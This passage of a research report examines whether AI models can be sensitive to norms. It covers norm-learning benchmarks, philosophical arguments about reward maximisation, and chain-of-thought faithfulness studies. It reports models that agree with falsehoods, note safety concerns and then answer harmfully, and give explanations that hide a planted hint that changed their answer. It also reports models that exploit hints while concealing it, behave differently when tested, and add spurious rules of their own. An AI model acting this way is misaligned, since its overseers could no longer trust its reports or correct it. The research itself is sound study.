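A language model steers the newcomer through 200 learning steps in the café. At each step it receives a picture and a text description, and it replies with its reasoning, its move, its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. Simple planning programs steer the other agents. Most of these agents follow the norm, but at least one does not, so the model always has violations to learn from. The researchers then freeze the model's last guess at the norm and run six new episodes for each norm, three in the café and three in a place new to the model, such as a bank or a library. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm.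 An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without violating the norm.

These are the results in the café, in per cent:

| | All norms | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 90.3 |
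| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 99.7 |
| Best human result per norm (25 norms) | 88.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 100.0 |

The first five columns give joint success, and the last gives the share of goals reached whether or not the newcomer broke the norm. All three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google respectively, could find their way around the café. When the researchers told Sol the norm, its joint success more than doubled, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm. Opus still reached 51.3 per cent in unfamiliar places, which suggests that it had learned something more general than which squares of the café to avoid. None of the four smaller models tested got above 4 per cent in either setting.

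The human figure of 88 per cent is based on only the best result for each norm. Li and colleagues recruited 50 people online and gave each of them two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. The aim was to check that people could solve the tasks at all, and the figure is not what an average person would score. The models, by contrast, had one learning run for each of the 50 norms, and every run counted.

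Joint success is also a lenient measure of what a model has learned, because an unnecessary rule lowers the score only if it gets in the way of the task. Someone who wrongly believes she must also avoid the left half of the café may still never break a norm about queues. The researchers used Sol to sort the rules in the models' final guesses, and it classed 43 per cent of Opus's rules as spurious, meaning that nothing in the norm or the instructions supported them. In one run, Opus correctly described a queue that bends left, then added an exit route and several no-go areas of its own.

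Requiring the newcomer to finish the task rules out one kind of empty compliance, avoiding sanctions by standing still. The researchers also trained small neural networks by trial and error, with a million practice steps for each norm. Without penalties for breaches and collisions, one type of network completed all its tasks in the café. With the penalties, its task success fell to 10.7 per cent and it spent more than half of its steps waiting.

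### Learning from one's own mistakes

The models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the newcomers went on breaking norms and being penalised. In one run, for example, Sol guessed at step 40 that agents must not move within a distance of six of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps the other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this rule, and no red cross appeared for any of them. Sol revised the guess only at step 96, after the newcomer made a move that drew a penalty.

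This run fits the wider pattern, in which guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. The human participants mostly said they had learned by watching others, or equally from others and from their own mistakes.

Some of the difference may come from the set-up. The prompts included a written record of the newcomer's own recent penalties, with up to five from earlier in the run, but another agent's penalty appeared only as a cross in the picture for one step. The newcomer was also told that a cross meant a breach, but not that every breach would get one. On a real road, seeing 173 drivers speed unpunished would not show that speeding is allowed. But breaches in the café regularly drew crosses, so 173 moves without one should have counted heavily against Sol's guess.

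Further training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best version was trained both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Its accuracy at judging rose from 53.4 per cent, close to chance, to 83.6 per cent, but its joint success in the full test rose only from zero to 13.7 per cent. It had learned to judge other agents' moves when prompted, but its guesses still barely changed in response to them.

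Li and colleagues imagine a robot starting work in a care home, where nobody has written down how to walk through the common room without disturbing the residents. A new staff member can learn much of this by watching. A robot that learns mainly from its own breaches has to disturb residents before it learns how to avoid it.

### When the only sanction is silence

A red cross shows a newcomer exactly who did something wrong and when. People often express disapproval by going quiet or leaving someone out, which is much less informative. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test based on these indirect sanctions.

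In their experiments, three language models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them, the background agents, know a norm about how to write messages. The third is a newcomer that does better on the questions if it can read the others' reasoning. The others share their reasoning if the newcomer's latest message satisfies the norm, and otherwise reply only "No response." The 48 norms include using a lightning-bolt emoji, ending with "(end)" and replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly observes at first and then takes part more and more.

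The researchers first tested a newcomer that remembered only its last ten discussions. It largely failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. But its instructions never mentioned a norm, only that it should find constructive ways to re-establish dialogue if other agents were unwilling to engage. Human newcomers often start with no more than this, so the test is fair, but it doesn't separate failing to suspect a norm from being unable to identify one. *NormGym*, by contrast, instructed the model to infer the group's norm.

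Wynn and colleagues then added "normative modules", which rewrite the newcomer's message before it goes out. The simplest edits the message to resemble the background agents' conversations. Another writes down a rule and then applies it. A contrastive module compares messages that got answers with messages that didn't, and a "theory of mind" module also estimates what each background agent takes the norm to be. Every module helped on at least some norms, but the size of the benefit depended heavily on the model behind it. Gemma 4 31B followed the norms 69 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 35 per cent for two smaller models.

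The module that never states a rule did best on average, at 61 per cent, which suggests that much of the success was mimicry. Small differences in wording also had large effects. With this module, Qwen3 8B opened its messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when the norm required that word, but complied less than 2 per cent of the time when the required word was "zorbax". The two norms differ only in the nonsense word, so a system that had learned one should have managed the other. Some other failures have more to do with execution than with learning. Norms that required a word an exact number of times had a success rate of only 17 per cent, and a model can learn such a rule and still miscount.

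The modules also make it harder to say what has the competence. In the simplest one, the researchers only asked the model to match the patterns in earlier conversations, but in the other three they told it that there was a norm or a set of criteria to find. In the contrastive and "theory of mind" modules, they also suggested where to look, for example in symbols or punctuation. Part of the sensitivity therefore belongs to the researchers, as it did to the engineers who rewrote the car's software after it ran a red light.

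### Telling norms from habits

A newcomer that copied everything the other agents did would often follow their norms by accident. To test for this, Wynn and colleagues gave individual background agents habits that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might require a smiley face, while one agent also wrote only in lower case. The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more of these habits it tended to copy, and many versions of the newcomer copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm was only to include a lightning bolt, but the module's written rule also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

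Copying everything is a reasonable strategy here. A message that contains all four items contains the lightning bolt, so it gets an answer, and the newcomer can't learn that the other three are unnecessary without leaving one out. To give copying a downside, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and had the background agents follow long-winded habits, such as writing a Shakespearean sonnet before answering. In an earlier experiment that Wynn and colleagues cite, preschool children copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside for them. The models, however, did not become more selective. Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly all of them, and for Gemma 4 31B both fell by more than half.

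*NormGym* gives a more favourable result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that never drew a sanction, such as pausing after every move. Sol still scored 100 per cent on six of the eight, and the researchers report that it never identified the habit as the norm. It did worse on the other two, each of which closed one of the doors. When the bottom door was closed, Sol appears to have read the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and it missed the rule about the door.

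The two results are compatible because the tests differed in several ways. Wynn and colleagues used two small models, Gemma-3 4B as the newcomer and GPT-5-nano for the background agents, and Sol is far more capable. Sol also had an easier task, since it already did perfectly on these norms without the distraction and could see a cross on every offender, while the newcomer in the debate saw only sanctions against itself. We can't tell which of these differences mattered most without running Sol in the debate or the small models in the café with the same distractions.

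Wynn and colleagues conclude that current AI systems are good at mimicry but cannot tell which behaviour a group enforces. This is a reasonable reading of the models they tested with distracting habits, but it goes too far as a claim about current systems in general, given what Sol did on six of the eight norms. Hadfield co-authored both studies, so they share an approach and are not fully independent evidence, but that makes their conflicting results more interesting.

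### How much sensitivity do the results show?

Opus and Sol both show some norm sensitivity. They sometimes corrected their guesses after breaking a norm, and often applied what they had learned in new places. When Sol was told one of the 50 norms in words, it followed that norm about nine times in ten. Its conduct therefore did depend on what the norm required, but a stated norm is also an instruction, and models are trained extensively to follow instructions.

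A yes or no answer would be misleading, so it is more useful to ask which norms an AI system picks up, from what evidence and with how much distraction. A model may respond to correction but hardly at all to example, as Sol did for 56 steps. It may also do well with one kind of norm and badly with another. Opus did much better than Sol on queues and worse on allocating seats and doors, though with a single learning run per norm, these gaps could partly be chance. Two models with the same overall score can differ in these respects.

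Both studies lack some of the tests that would distinguish sensitivity to a norm from the avoidance of penalties. In *NormGym* the norm never changes during a run, no one penalises a newcomer for correct conduct, and the penalties stay in force during the final episodes. The debate also keeps its norm and sanction in place throughout. A program that minimised expected fines could in principle score 100 per cent on either test. Researchers could check whether Opus responds to anything besides penalties by telling it that the crosses and the loss of points had stopped while the community still followed the norm, and seeing whether it still used the permitted door. Some philosophers would deny that even this could show real sensitivity, whatever the result.

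Scores on such tests cannot settle whether a system is answerable. Li and colleagues also ran a route-planning program with the norm built in as an infinite penalty on every forbidden move. It scored 100 per cent on all four families, but nobody would ask it to justify its route. The best human results on the allocation norms averaged only 67 per cent. Yet we could ask a participant why she had taken a seat reserved for another group, and she might explain that she had mixed up the colours or admit that she had been careless.

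Nobody in either study asks the newcomer for a justification. The models in the café write out their reasoning before each move, but no one challenges it, and it may not reflect what produced the move. In the debate, a newcomer that breaks the norm gets only the reply "No response." No one tells it what it supposedly did wrong, which anyone would need to know to answer for it.

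## Is there a reason in principle why AI systems could not be sensitive to norms?

Suppose Claude Opus 5 kept using the permitted door in the café after the crosses and the lost points had stopped. Some philosophers would still deny that it was responding to the norm, because of how its developers trained it. Sarma (2026) claims to prove in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that no system built to maximise a reward can be governed by norms, however capable it becomes. If the proof works, tests like the ones in the café measure only how well such systems imitate sensitivity to norms.

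### The argument from a single score

Sarma's main target is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for turning a text predictor into a usable assistant. Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. People then rank the network's answers, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a single number that predicts how people would rank it. They then adjust the first network to make answers with high numbers more likely.

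We can set out the argument in six steps:

1. To be governed by norms, a system must treat some boundaries as ones it may not cross, and must not trade them against other goods.
2. It must also have an alarm that halts what it is doing when it is about to cross such a boundary. The boundary itself has to set off the alarm, and a comparison of expected rewards does not count.
3. Training from human feedback turns every value into a single number.
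4. A system trained in this way does nothing except maximise that number.
5. A system that only maximises one number will cross any boundary for a large enough gain elsewhere. It also never halts, because it simply moves to the option with the next best score.
6. So a system trained in this way is not governed by norms, and making it larger or training it further by the same method cannot change that.

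Sarma calls the refusal to trade "incommensurability" and the power to halt "apophatic responsiveness". Sarma counts anything with both as an agent, whatever it is made of, and everything else as an instrument. People may use this combined capacity well or badly, but on Sarma's view it does not come in degrees.

### Must a norm never give way?

Other considerations can outweigh most everyday norms. A driver may edge past a red light to let an ambulance through, and the philosopher W. D. Ross gave the example of someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to prevent a serious accident. If being governed by a norm meant never weighing it against anything, a driver who blocked the ambulance would be better governed by the norm than one who let it through. Sarma can answer that only certain boundaries have to be absolute, or that the real norm already contains an exception for ambulances. A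 narrower version of the premise seems right, namely that some considerations should not count at all. For example, being late is no reason to run a red light, however late the driver is.

A single numerical score can give accuracy strict priority over user satisfaction. In Sarma's illustration, factual accuracy adds 100 points to an answer's score and user satisfaction adds 10, and the system sacrifices accuracy as soon as doing so brings 101 points of satisfaction. This can happen only if satisfaction can reach 101 points. Suppose instead that the score is R = 100A + S, where A is 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one, and S, the user's satisfaction, lies between 0 and 10. Every accurate answer then scores at least 100 and every inaccurate one at most 10, so a system that maximised R would never knowingly give a false answer to please someone when it had a true one to give.

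When the system is unsure whether an answer is accurate, it will again trade accuracy for satisfaction. If p is the probability that the answer is accurate and S is its satisfaction score, the expected score is 100p + S, so the system would accept a drop of almost 0.1 in p in exchange for ten more points of satisfaction. That would be a serious weakness in a source of medical advice. Still, people who drive to work accept a small chance of breaking the traffic code, and we don't conclude that they are insensitive to it.

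Developers could try making the penalty for a breach infinite. Sarma replies that this is mathematically unstable and is still a form of maximising. The worry about instability has some force, because every option with the slightest chance of a breach would then be infinitely bad, and the system could not rank them. Sarma also rejects ranking the values strictly, with accuracy always first, on the ground that the system must decide when it has enough accuracy before it turns to satisfaction, and that this threshold amounts to a price. But a strict ranking has no threshold, since it consults satisfaction only to choose between answers that tie on accuracy. (Exact ties are rare, so engineers would probably allow some tolerance, and the objection would apply to that.)

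### Can an alarm recognise a breach without thinking?

Sarma illustrates the need for an alarm with the example of an aircraft whose instruments give contradictory readings in a storm. The autopilot keeps computing the best course from them, while a human pilot realises something is wrong and stops. According to Sarma, the pilot's alarm cannot itself be reasoning, because a monitor that reasoned would depend on the capacity it was supposed to check. It would therefore need a second monitor, which would need a third. To end the regress, the alarm has to work like the pain that pulls a hand off a hot stove, or like a watchdog timer, a device that resets a computer when its software hangs.

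Reflexes also misfire. Because of the regress, a reasoning monitor cannot guarantee its own soundness, but no one who follows a norm has that guarantee.

This is also in tension with what Sarma says about norms. Unlike a rule such as "do not output this word", a norm such as "do not assert something without adequate evidence" applies to situations that nobody foresaw, and Sarma holds that no finite list of rules can capture it. A mechanism as simple as a pain reflex could hardly detect a breach of that norm in a new situation. An experienced editor may see that a claim lacks support without working through an argument, but she learned to do this from many examples, which is roughly how neural networks learn to recognise things. If learned recognition counts as sensitivity to norms in the editor, Sarma needs a further reason why it does not count in a network.

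Sarma's reason is that whatever the network recognises becomes one more quantity in a sum it maximises. The whole proof therefore depends on the claim that a system trained on a score does nothing but maximise it.

### From the training score to the trained system

Sarma is right that training needs a single numerical score. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, works by calculating which small changes would improve that score.

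But choosing a system by its score does not make the system pursue the score. Engineers could write a thousand short control programs for a car, score each one in a driving simulator and keep the winner, which may consist mainly of the line "if the light is red, stop". No reward would make this program run the light, because nothing in it refers to the score or to any other reward. The program is not norm-sensitive, since it would go on stopping if the city repealed the rule. But it shows that a system selected by a single score can still have absolute limits on what it does.

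A language model is far more complicated, but what it does also differs from the criterion developers used to select it. Developers usually stop running the reward model once training is over. At each step of an answer, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program picks one, often partly at random. Sarma allows for the randomness but otherwise describes the system as always producing the highest-scoring sequence. But even a program that always picks the most probable token maximises only the probability of that token, not the reward or the probability of the whole answer.

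Training has made well-rewarded answers more probable. To produce them, the network may have learned a fixed refusal, a rule of thumb about polite phrasing, a grasp of what counts as evidence, or something like the pursuit of approval. We would have to examine the particular network to find out which.

We can describe any behaviour, even self-sacrifice, as maximising something. Sarma makes this point when defending human agency against theories that treat the brain as an optimiser, and adds that we cannot tell from such descriptions what kind of architecture norms require. The same is true when we describe a language model this way.

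Sarma also points to well-known failures. Models agree with users' false statements, invent facts and write reasoning that does not constrain their conclusions. A system that trades truth for approval would be expected to agree with falsehoods, but so would one that has learned a crude habit of agreeing politely. An experiment could help to separate the two by increasing the approval a model can gain from agreeing and checking whether it abandons the truth at a predictable level. Sarma, however, holds that outside observation can show that the alarm is missing but never that it is present. On that view, a model's failures count against it but its refusals never count in its favour, so its record can hardly be a fair test of the proof.

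### Would people pass the same test?

Natural selection shaped people according to something close to a single score, the number of descendants they left. Sarma replies that this does not make people maximisers, because evolution produced "adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers". A person's fear of heights, for example, operates without any calculation about descendants.

This seems correct, and it is the same as the point about the car program. If selection by a score can produce creatures that don't pursue the score, then training by a score might produce networks that don't pursue it either. Sarma could say that gradient descent shapes a network much more finely than evolution shapes a brain, since it adjusts every connection directly and leaves less to later development. Trained networks may therefore track their scores more closely, but this would be a difference of degree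 that someone has to measure, so it would not provide the proof Sarma wanted.

People also cross boundaries under pressure. Sarma says that a system which gives up a boundary for enough reward never had one, only a strong preference. But when a human executive gives one up, Sarma says the executive has failed to use a capacity they still have. Yielding to pressure therefore can't distinguish the model from the executive. Sarma has to appeal to the model's architecture instead, so the argument again depends on the disputed claim about maximising.

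The argument therefore supports only a conditional claim, that a system which did nothing except maximise an expected score would be like the car that minimises fines, whatever its record. Sarma leaves open the case of a system that combines an optimiser with some other component, calling it "an empirical design question". Developers already add separate classifiers that intercept forbidden outputs. Sarma regards such a filter as external management of an instrument, but whether it is external depends on where we draw the system's boundary, as it did with the engineers who rewrote the car's software.

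### When two norms pull apart

Millière (2025) makes a less sweeping criticism in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, which argues that training has so far given language models only shallow dispositions that break down when norms conflict. Developers mostly aim for assistants that are helpful, honest and harmless. These norms are often compatible, but they can conflict. For example, if a caller asks a hospital's chatbot for a patient's room number and says she is his sister, helping her could violate the patient's privacy.

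Millière thinks the training is shallow in two ways. First, it makes the model's unwanted abilities harder to reach but does not remove them. He cites evidence that it mainly changes the first few tokens of replies to sensitive requests, and that a few further training examples can bring harmful behaviour back. Second, it reinforces particular responses to particular kinds of prompt. A model that has learned to refuse to give instructions for building a bomb will usually also refuse for a missile, but it may not extend this to an unfamiliar request in which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Its response then depends on which disposition the wording activates more strongly.

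People can do something else in such cases, on his account. They can notice the conflict, ask how much each norm matters here, and override their first reaction. They often fail to, as when a fraudster poses as a colleague with an urgent deadline and an employee gives him access to confidential files. Millière replies that people fail mainly when they are hurried, stressed or overloaded, and that practice makes them better at it. He lists what a model would need in order to deliberate about norms:

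- It reliably detects conflicts between norms, including new ones.
- It accurately judges how relevant and how strong each norm is in the situation.
- It resolves the conflict in a principled way by weighing the two.
- It then acts on the result.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but this does not guarantee that they are sensitive to norms. Millière found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company, sometimes noted a safety concern in its written steps and then produced the harmful answer anyway. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, resisted manipulation better than the company's earlier GPT-4o on one benchmark, but it still failed against 28 per cent of the attacks. On a public testing platform, attackers succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced both R1 and o1, so these results are weak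 evidence about Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Millière does not think the problem is insoluble. He sees promise in OpenAI's "deliberative alignment". This method first trains a model to refer to written safety policies in its reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning, with another model as judge, to improve that reasoning. In early results the model blocked more harmful requests and refused fewer legitimate ones. The drop in mistaken refusals matters because a model could resist every attack by refusing everything, without any grasp of the norms. This reinforcement learning still depends on a score, so Millière's hopes conflict with Sarma's proof.

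He may put too much emphasis on explicit deliberation. The driver who brakes at a red light in the middle of a conversation doesn't deliberate, and we still count her as following the norm. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* distinguishes analytical competence, which is understanding reasons, from behavioural competence, a disposition to act in line with one's reasons. Someone may have either without the other. A model might therefore weigh norms well without writing anything down, or write down the right consideration without acting on it, as R1 did.

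A model that violates norms under attack may still have some sensitivity to them. The employee who helped the fraudster was responding to a real norm about helping colleagues, but she weighed it badly. Millière's evidence is consistent with a model that is sensitive to norms in familiar situations but not in strange ones.

### Commitment as doing one's best under pressure

Brendan Fleig-Goldstein, a philosopher at Brown University, accepts much of this criticism and concludes that developers have the wrong goal. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) argues that conformity to norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. It isn't necessary because we hold people responsible when they break norms, and it isn't sufficient because the conduct must also come from the agent in the right way. He thinks what matters is whether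 the agent has a normative commitment, meaning a lasting attachment to a norm rather than the kind of commitment a speaker makes by promising. Someone with a normative commitment is prepared to accept criticism for falling short and to try to do better.

Looking for commitments inside a neural network is hard, so Fleig-Goldstein proposes a test of behaviour. The experimenter chooses a goal, such as obeying the traffic code. A system is "resource-rational" if it does as well at that goal as anything with the same limits could do in that environment. The limits include everything that impedes its performance, such as a small memory, hunger or a misleading instruction. The experimenter then changes the limits. A system with a "meta-reflective capacity" adapts its strategy to stay resource-rational. Fleig-Goldstein argues that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a commitment to the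 goal.

On this account, commitments vary in strength. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry and a restaurant has nothing else, a second only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. If B(x) is the set of limits under which x stops doing its best, then x is more committed than y when B(x) is a proper subset of B(y), meaning that every limit that stops x also stops y, and at least one other limit stops only y. Often neither set contains the other. If one vegan gives in only when the menu has no vegan option and another only to avoid social awkwardness, we can't say who is more committed.

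The test can also distinguish between two people who would both eat meat on the island. One thinks it is wrong but gives in, while the other thinks the norm has an exception for survival. More willpower might stop the first person from eating meat, but it wouldn't change what the second does, because she is already following the norm as she understands it.

Fleig-Goldstein concludes that current language models have genuine but limited commitments, even though developers trained them with rewards. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would answer that 3 + 3 is 6, then often agree that it was 7 if the user said so. GPT-4 held to 6, which he takes as a sign of commitment to rational norms. By contrast, some image generators draw an elephant when a user asks for a room without one, apologise when the user complains, and then draw another elephant. Repeating the mistake after several corrections suggests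 that any commitment is very weak, though a single mistake would not show a lack of commitment.

The arithmetic example needs a second test, because a model that never changed its answers would also stick to 6. The experimenter should check that GPT-4 changes its answer when the user's correction is right. This repeats the honking test with both good and bad criticism.

The definition is also very broad. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster would be committed to toasting if it fetched bread and ordered more when it ran out, and that even a stream that flows around obstacles might count as committed, very weakly, to flowing downhill. He replies that weak commitments do not make anything responsible. A harder case is an agent that recycles only to win people's trust before deceiving them. He says it has a real but limited commitment to recycling, which serves a larger commitment to deceit.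 Such an agent may adapt to every obstacle to recycling without caring whether the norm requires it. His test therefore measures persistence in doing what a norm requires, which is only part of being sensitive to the norm.

He would ask which limitation caused a breach to decide whether the system is responsible for it. A driver who misses a change in the speed limit because another car is overtaking her dangerously has an excuse. If she missed it because she was upset about work, she deserves a ticket but keeps her licence. If she has repeatedly driven drunk, she has shown she is not competent to drive. He sorts the cases mainly by whether the agent could reasonably have overcome the limitation. Language models have some limitations without a close human counterpart, such as losing track of information in the middle of a long text, and he thinks we have yet to decide which of these to excuse.

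### Acting from a norm without feeling anything

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that neither of the two "moral powers" described by the political philosopher John Rawls requires sentience, by which they mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Their argument bears on the objection that a being with no feelings cannot really care about a norm. Rawls held that anyone with both powers counts as a full member of society in questions of justice. The first power is the capacity to form and pursue an idea of what is good for oneself. The second is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand and apply fair principles and to act from them, "and not merely in accordance with" them.

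Understanding a principle and applying it to cases are cognitive abilities that an examiner can test. Acting from a principle looks like a matter of inner motive, but Rawls distinguished it from mere compliance because he was worried about citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them and would defect if the balance of power changed. Such people are dangerous because their compliance is fragile, whatever they feel. On this reading, acting from a principle means keeping to it robustly, including when defection would be advantageous. Feelings may produce that robustness in people, and training, a written constitution or a monitor that intercepts forbidden actions might produce it in an AI system.

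Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that we can't inspect people's motives with certainty either. Kant noted that we are never quite sure whether we ourselves have acted from duty. With an AI system, researchers can at least vary the circumstances. For instance, they could put it in the majority in one simulated vote and the minority in another, and see whether it applies the same principles when those principles count against it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar concede that a capable system may recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere.

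Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe the possibility as "already partially realized". Frontier models, the most capable ones available, can explain the main moral theories, pick out the morally relevant features of new cases and adjust their conduct to long documents of principles. These abilities are better evidence of understanding and applying norms than of acting from them under pressure, where Millière found that models fall short. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar deny that current systems have the two powers. They doubt that a language model without additional components ever will, and expect that it will take deliberate design. They also cite Semler (2024), who argues that AI systems may possess moral concepts and moral understanding and respond to moral reasons.

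Robustness across circumstances may not be enough to distinguish acting from a norm from acting out of fear. Someone who never cheats because she believes that God sees everything and punishes cheats will stay honest in any circumstances, since she always expects cheating to leave her worse off. In Hart's terms, she may feel obliged without accepting an obligation, like someone who hands over money to a gunman. To find out whether she accepts one, we would have to change her belief about punishment as well as her circumstances. The same is true of a model that has learned in training to expect correction everywhere.

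### Is the obstacle political?

People predict one another, but they also judge thoughts and actions as correct or incorrect, and regulate themselves and others accordingly. Some philosophers think language models lack these attitudes for ethical and political reasons, not because of a technical barrier. On this view, developers have not built a system with such attitudes because it would have a claim to something like the status of a person, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use it as a tool.

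This report agrees with Howells-Whitaker and Lazar that an AI system sensitive to norms would be a product of choice and that its status would then become a problem. Their view is less convincing as an explanation of what models lack today. Developers try to make models notice and correct their own mistakes, and they would profit from succeeding. Opus and Sol often failed to work out the norm in *NormGym* even when researchers had told them to look for one, and fear of conferring status does not explain that failure. Even if a model had the attitudes that sensitivity to norms requires, this would not settle its status if standing in a practice is something that other people confer.

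### What an experiment could and could not settle

Parts of this dispute are empirical, and evidence could prove the disputants wrong about them. Researchers can investigate whether a trained model pursues its training score, whether newer models handle conflicting norms better than R1 did, whether a model that resists bad criticism accepts good criticism, and whether a model behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is checking.

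A customer-service model might pass every such test on the norm against giving out customers' addresses. It would keep addresses private despite flattery and threats, and when it believed that no one would find out. It would release one to a paramedic in a real emergency, and it would stop withholding a customer's address once the customer had agreed to publish it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would have good grounds to say that the model acts from the norm, and Fleig-Goldstein would credit it with a strong commitment. Millière might want to know how it weighed the emergency against privacy, but the test results would already cover much of what he asks. Sarma would still deny that the model is sensitive to the norm if it had no alarm outside its optimisation, and no further test of its behaviour could change that verdict.

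At that point they disagree about what "acting from a norm" means. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take it to be a pattern of conduct across real and possible situations, together with the understanding that guides it, while Sarma takes it to be a particular kind of mechanism. A company needs to know about the pattern before it trusts the model with addresses. We might reasonably want more before assigning praise or blame, since the agent that recycles in order to deceive can show an impressive pattern too.

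Findings about how a model works internally could still cast doubt on either definition. If researchers found that the model estimated the likely approval before every refusal, and that changing this estimate changed its answer, Sarma would be right about that model, and its good record would look more like that of the fine-minimising car. If they found instead that recognising a private address led the model to refuse regardless of the likely approval, it would be hard to say what the missing alarm would add.

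## Do the reasons a model writes explain what it does?

People who deal with a customer-service model can't examine its network, but they can read what it writes. Suppose a caller asks for a customer's address. A reasoning model may write several paragraphs weighing the caller's story before refusing. If the caller objects, it may say that it was protecting the customer's privacy and that company policy forbids sharing personal details. If an employee wrote the same words, we would normally take them as her reasons. Whether they explain the model's refusal depends on when the model wrote them and what its developers rewarded.

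### How models come to write reasons

The paragraphs before the refusal are a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. A language model generates each token based on the text so far, so the chain of thought can change the answer. Developers train this text mostly by giving the model problems whose answers a program can check, then using reinforcement learning to make chains of thought that end in correct answers more likely. This rewards text for helping the model reach a correct answer, but not for listing everything that influenced the answer.

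The model explains its refusal to the caller only after refusing, so the explanation can't have influenced the refusal. It generates the explanation by reading the conversation, including its own refusal, and continuing the text. Developers train the model to make highly rated replies more likely. Raters can tell whether an explanation sounds sensible, but usually not whether it is true, so a plausible false explanation can score as well as a true one.

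The remark about company policy repeats a rule that somebody supplied. A deployer can put rules in the model's instructions, and developers train models on longer published documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In Anthropic's original method, constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own draft answers using written principles, and the developers then train it on the revisions.

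OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the method Millière found promising, trains the model's reasoning as well. Developers first show a model the relevant safety policy and collect answers whose chains of thought refer to it. A second model, which also has the policy, picks out the good examples. The developers then train the model on these examples without the policy in the prompt, so that it learns to recall the policy. During later reinforcement learning, the judging model sees the answers but not the chains of thought, because rewarding the reasoning could teach the model to write reasoning that only looks good.

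A model with this training will often cite the right rule, but it learned to do so from examples full of citations. The citation is good evidence of which rule the developers supplied, and weaker evidence that a refusal depended on that rule. If the rule is in the deployer's instructions, we can test this by changing it. For example, if the deployer now allows the model to share addresses with couriers, but the model still refuses them and cites the old policy, its refusal didn't depend on the instruction. A rule that a model absorbed in training is harder to test because someone has to retrain the model.

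A model's chain of thought can differ sharply from its later explanation. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, includes an example from DeepSeek-R1. R1 had to choose a doctor's next step for an 87-year-old woman who is nearly blind, probably faces amputations and refuses insulin, knowing that she will die without it. She is alert and shows no sign of depression. The prompt also contained a snippet of code implying that the accepted answer was B, asking a court to appoint a guardian.

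In its chain of thought, R1 repeatedly concluded that the doctor should respect the refusal (option C). It also kept returning to the code, and once proposed answering B because of it. The last line still favoured C, but R1 answered B. Its visible explanation made a reasonable case for a guardian, pointing out that the woman had no family and that the decision was irreversible, but didn't mention the code.

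### Planting a cause and looking for it in the text

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning describes what produced its output. Researchers can't look up what produced an output, so they introduce a possible cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

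Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave models prompts with a built-in bias, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer credited to an expert. The bias changed the models' answers, but their explanations didn't mention it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a hint, it mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. When the Anthropic researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints, the models exploited them more but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

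Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download. Suppose a model picks C when given only the question, but picks B when the researcher adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. This counts as a case of influence. The model's written reasoning is faithful if it gives the professor's view as the reason for choosing B, but not if it only presents arguments for B.

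The 12 models each answered 498 questions with each of five hints that added text to the prompt, giving 29,880 hinted answers. They switched to the suggested wrong answer 10,276 times, about 34 per cent of the runs. Claude Sonnet 4, which Young used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 7,161 of these cases, a faithfulness rate of 69.7 per cent. Young left a sixth hint, which only reordered the options, out of this main rate.

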